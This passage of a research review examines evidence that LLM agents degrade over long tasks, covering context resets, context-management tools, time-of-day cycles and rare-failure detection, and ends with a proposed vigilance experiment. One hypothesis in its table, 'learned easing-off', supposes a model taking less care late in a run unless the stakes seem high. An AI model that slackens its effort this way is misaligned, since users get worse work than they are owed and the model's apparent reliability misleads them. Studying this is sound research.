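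*LongDS-Bench* tested a reset that cleared the agent's working environment but kept the conversation. Agents answered a series of linked questions about a dataset, averaging roughly 33 per task. They wrote Python code in a session that kept every variable they created, including any faulty ones.

Across five models, accuracy was nearly 47 percentage points lower in the last tenth of a task than in the first. Agents also took 4.3 fewer steps per question late in a task than early on. Both changes occurred in ordinary runs without a reset. Agents may take fewer steps late in a task because they have already cleaned the data and built the main tables, so the drop doesn't necessarily show declining effort.

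The questions also changed as the task went on. Some asked the agent to return to an earlier version of the analysis, which can't happen at the start, and the models got only 22 percent of these right. The fall in accuracy therefore reflects harder questions and errors carried over from earlier steps, as well as any decline in the agent.

In the reset experiment, the researchers cleared GPT-5.4's variables once, at question 2, 4, 6 or 15, and compared its later answers with those it gave to the same questions in an uninterrupted run. After the reset, accuracy rose slightly on tasks where the uninterrupted run had scored below 70 percent and fell substantially on tasks where it had scored above 70 percent. The researchers conclude that a reset removes faulty work from weak runs and useful work from strong ones.

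The grouping creates a problem, because a task that scores unusually low in one run will tend to score higher in the next even if nothing changes, and one that scores unusually high will tend to score lower. GPT-5.4's overall score had a standard deviation of 0.81 points across three full runs. Since that score is an average over 68 tasks, this implies a variation of about 7 points on a single task, compared with a spread of about 31 points between tasks. This rough estimate suggests that repeating the run should move the weak and strong groups by only a point or two.

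The slight gain in weak runs could therefore be chance, but the substantial loss in strong runs probably isn't. The experiment is good evidence that resets can destroy useful work, but only weak evidence that they help. It also can't test whether a long context or a record of errors causes the decline, because the agent could still read the whole conversation.

In *CTXAgent*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) varied the context itself. They ran seven recent models through conversations of 101 to 115 turns. Each conversation mixed 34 programming exercises with scientific coding problems, questions about facts mentioned earlier, and standing instructions, such as ending every reply with a particular line. In one version, the models had tools to summarise or trim their history at any point, while in the other, the history grew to between 230,000 and 430,000 tokens.

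Managing the context made little difference to accuracy. Both versions had near-perfect scores on the programming exercises and the memory questions. The scientific problems were harder. Each model was scored on 80 steps in each version, and OpenAI's Astra passed 71 with the tools and 76 without. Even if the tools had never helped Astra pass a step it otherwise failed, so that all five differences went the same way, the standard test for paired results would give a p-value of 0.06.

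In harder sessions, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did better with the tools, while Claude Fable 5.1's score fell by 11 percent. Each model had 51 scored items per version, so that fall is at most five or six items. Managing the context had a clearer benefit for cost, which fell by 16 to 58 percent for Opus and Sol.

Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder never summarised their history, and Sonnet 5.5 did so in only one of its three mixed sessions, so these models did not provide a real test. The other models usually kept their contexts below 100,000 tokens, so for them the comparison was between a moderately long context and a very long one.

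The version without tools is also some of the best evidence that strong agents don't necessarily decline over long runs. Those models solved nearly all the programming exercises in a context that grew to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and all but Muse Wonder followed the standing instructions in more than 99 percent of replies. However, these tasks may have been too easy to reveal a small decline.

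### Time of day

An agent has no body clock, but it usually runs on servers that are busier at some hours than others. If its answers were worse when the servers were busy, an agent that started in the early morning could get worse by noon because of server load, not the length of its run.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for such cycles. They asked a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months. The question had four options, and the model earned a quarter of a point for each option it correctly chose or left out. Its score averaged 0.632 and showed no overall trend.

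Tschisgale and Wulff then used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of measurements into regular waves of different lengths. Six waves were statistically significant, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. The two conclude that regular cycles account for about 20 percent of the variation. None of the six waves had a period of 24 hours, and they suggest this is because the daily pattern changes over the week.

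Their own figures suggest that most of this pattern could be chance. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26. Averages of ten such answers would vary even if the model never changed, with a variance of

$$\frac{0.26^2}{10} \approx 0.0068$$

The strength of the six waves and their reported 20 percent share imply that the total variance of the averages was about 0.0069. Random differences between answers therefore account for nearly all of it, though a small cycle could still exist.

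The number of tests matters too. The analysis covered about 88 frequencies, each with a 5 percent chance of appearing significant by luck. That would produce four or five false positives on average, close to the six waves the analysis found.

Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that server load might cause the daily cycles, since a provider could send some requests to a compressed model at busy times. They didn't measure load, and they recommend repeating the test on a locally hosted model, where other users can't affect the results. Their explanation is still a guess, and the cycles themselves may not exist.

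Even a real cycle wouldn't be evidence of fatigue, because every question started with a new context and GPT-4o had done no earlier work that could have affected its answer. Clock time can still distort studies of long runs. Researchers can guard against this by starting runs at random hours and regularly giving the same test items to a fresh copy of the model.

### Rare signals

Most studies of agents score every step, so they don't test whether a model starts to overlook rare events, as people do on a long watch.

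Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, comes closer. Mao had three small open models call a tool repeatedly, varied its chance of failure from one call in five to one in 10,000, and measured the length of each model's explanation of a failure and its stated confidence. Drawing on vigilance research, Mao hypothesized that explanations would get longer as failures became rarer, because each failure would be more surprising. Beyond some point they would get shorter, because the model would treat the failure as noise.

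On average across all the ways of asking for an explanation, the models' explanations got shorter as failures became rarer. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, the average length rose to 28.4 words at a failure rate of one in 20, then settled at 17 to 19 words at the three lowest rates. Mao had predicted a collapse, but describes this result as a rise followed by a plateau.

The study provides little evidence about whether models miss rare events, because a model that must explain every failure as it happens can't overlook one. A short explanation may also be adequate. Mao points out that his design doesn't provide the hits and false alarms needed for signal detection analysis.

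The lowest failure rates were also hard to test. At one failure in 10,000 calls, a run of 1,000 calls has less than a 10 percent chance of containing any. The main experiment produced no failures at the three lowest rates, so Mao ran another with guaranteed failures. The software also limited and summarised the models' history, so a model couldn't read a full record of thousands of successful calls.

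One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, sometimes reported its confidence without being asked, and in some runs the figure fell step by step over the trials. The model could have been continuing a pattern in its context, since a series of falling numbers makes another lower number more likely, so the decline isn't clear evidence of growing doubt or tiredness.

Mao uses the human results only to make predictions about behaviour, and doesn't claim that models and people share a mechanism. He regards human vigilance as a matter of attention and physiology, with no obvious equivalent in a system that predicts the next token.

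### A Mackworth watch for agents

None of the agent studies described so far combines rare signals, items of equal difficulty and a count of false alarms over time. A fairly inexpensive experiment could. An agent would read 400 pairs of long codes, one pair per message, and answer "same" or "different" each time. The signal would be a pair that differs by a single character. One pair in 50 would be a signal, and the rest would match. Each answer would depend only on the current pair and the original instructions, so earlier mistakes couldn't carry over into later answers.

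The experimenter would place the same pairs early in some runs and late in others, so that the pairs themselves couldn't cause any difference between blocks. The codes should be long enough that the model misses some signals and raises some false alarms. A few signals should have half of their characters changed, making them obvious enough that missing one reveals a lapse.

With four blocks of 100 pairs, each block has only two signals. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* points out that human vigilance tests also produce too few responses for reliable scores. Researchers can repeat a model's first watch 300 times, which they can't do with a person. Across 300 runs, each block would contain 600 signals and 29,400 non-signals. If the model detected about 85 percent of the signals, the standard error of the difference in detection rate between two blocks would be about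 2 percentage points, so a 10-point loss like the one in Mackworth's study would be easy to see.

Researchers would then calculate sensitivity and the response criterion for each block. If the criterion became stricter, the cause might be the hundreds of "same" answers in the model's context. Varying how often signals appear would test this. If the model copies its past answers, it should become more reluctant to report signals when they are rarer, even if all its past answers were correct.

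Telling the model how often signals occur would distinguish copying from a sensible adjustment. A model that knows the true rate from the first pair has no good reason to become stricter, so if it still does, that would point to copying.

If the model did decline, changing the run before the last block could show why. The table gives the detection rates expected under each explanation, assuming that detection started at 85 percent and ended at 75 percent in an ordinary run. The column for a constant error rate shows the rates expected if there were no decline. "Learned easing-off" means that the model has learned in training to take less care as the context grows, unless the task seems important.

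| Before the last block | Constant error rate | Long context | Earlier errors | Learned easing-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 85% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| One-hour pause | 85% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Context cleared except for instructions | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| All past answers corrected | 85% | 75% | 85% | 75% |
| Message raising the stakes | 85% | 75% | 75% | 85% |

The reset is a fairer test here than in *LongDS-Bench* or *CTXAgent* because the pairs are independent, so the agent loses nothing it needs. Correcting the past answers would separate the effect of errors from the effect of length. Another version of the test could replace the history with the same amount of unrelated text. If performance fell just as much, the model's earlier work wouldn't be needed to explain the decline.

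The message about stakes needs two controls. One is a neutral message of the same length, since any interruption might break a pattern of repeated answers. The other is the stakes message given at the start of a run. If the stakes message raised detection from 85 to 90 percent early in a run and from 75 to 80 percent late, it would have made the model more careful without reversing the decline. A gain of 5 points early and 15 points late would be much better evidence that the model had been making less effort as the run went on.

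The software could also test the effect of pace by presenting ten pairs per message instead of one, and the effect of load by asking the model to keep a running count of some feature of the codes. If the model's error rate is constant over a run, either change could lower accuracy from the start but would not make any decline steeper. The longer messages would also let researchers compare accuracy on the first and tenth pairs in a reply.

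Researchers could test a fatigue measure such as Marwah and colleagues' index more strictly than has been done so far by calculating it before each signal and checking whether it predicts misses better than context length and the number of earlier errors do. If it didn't, the index would add nothing to those simpler explanations. If it did, researchers would still need to change the state it measures and see whether detection improved.

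People could do the same watch with shorter codes, but pace would affect the comparison. An agent gets the next pair only after it answers, whereas Mackworth's pointer kept moving whether or not people responded. Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that people perform better on vigilance tasks when they control the pace. The human version should therefore include one group that sets its own pace and another that sees the pairs at a fixed speed.
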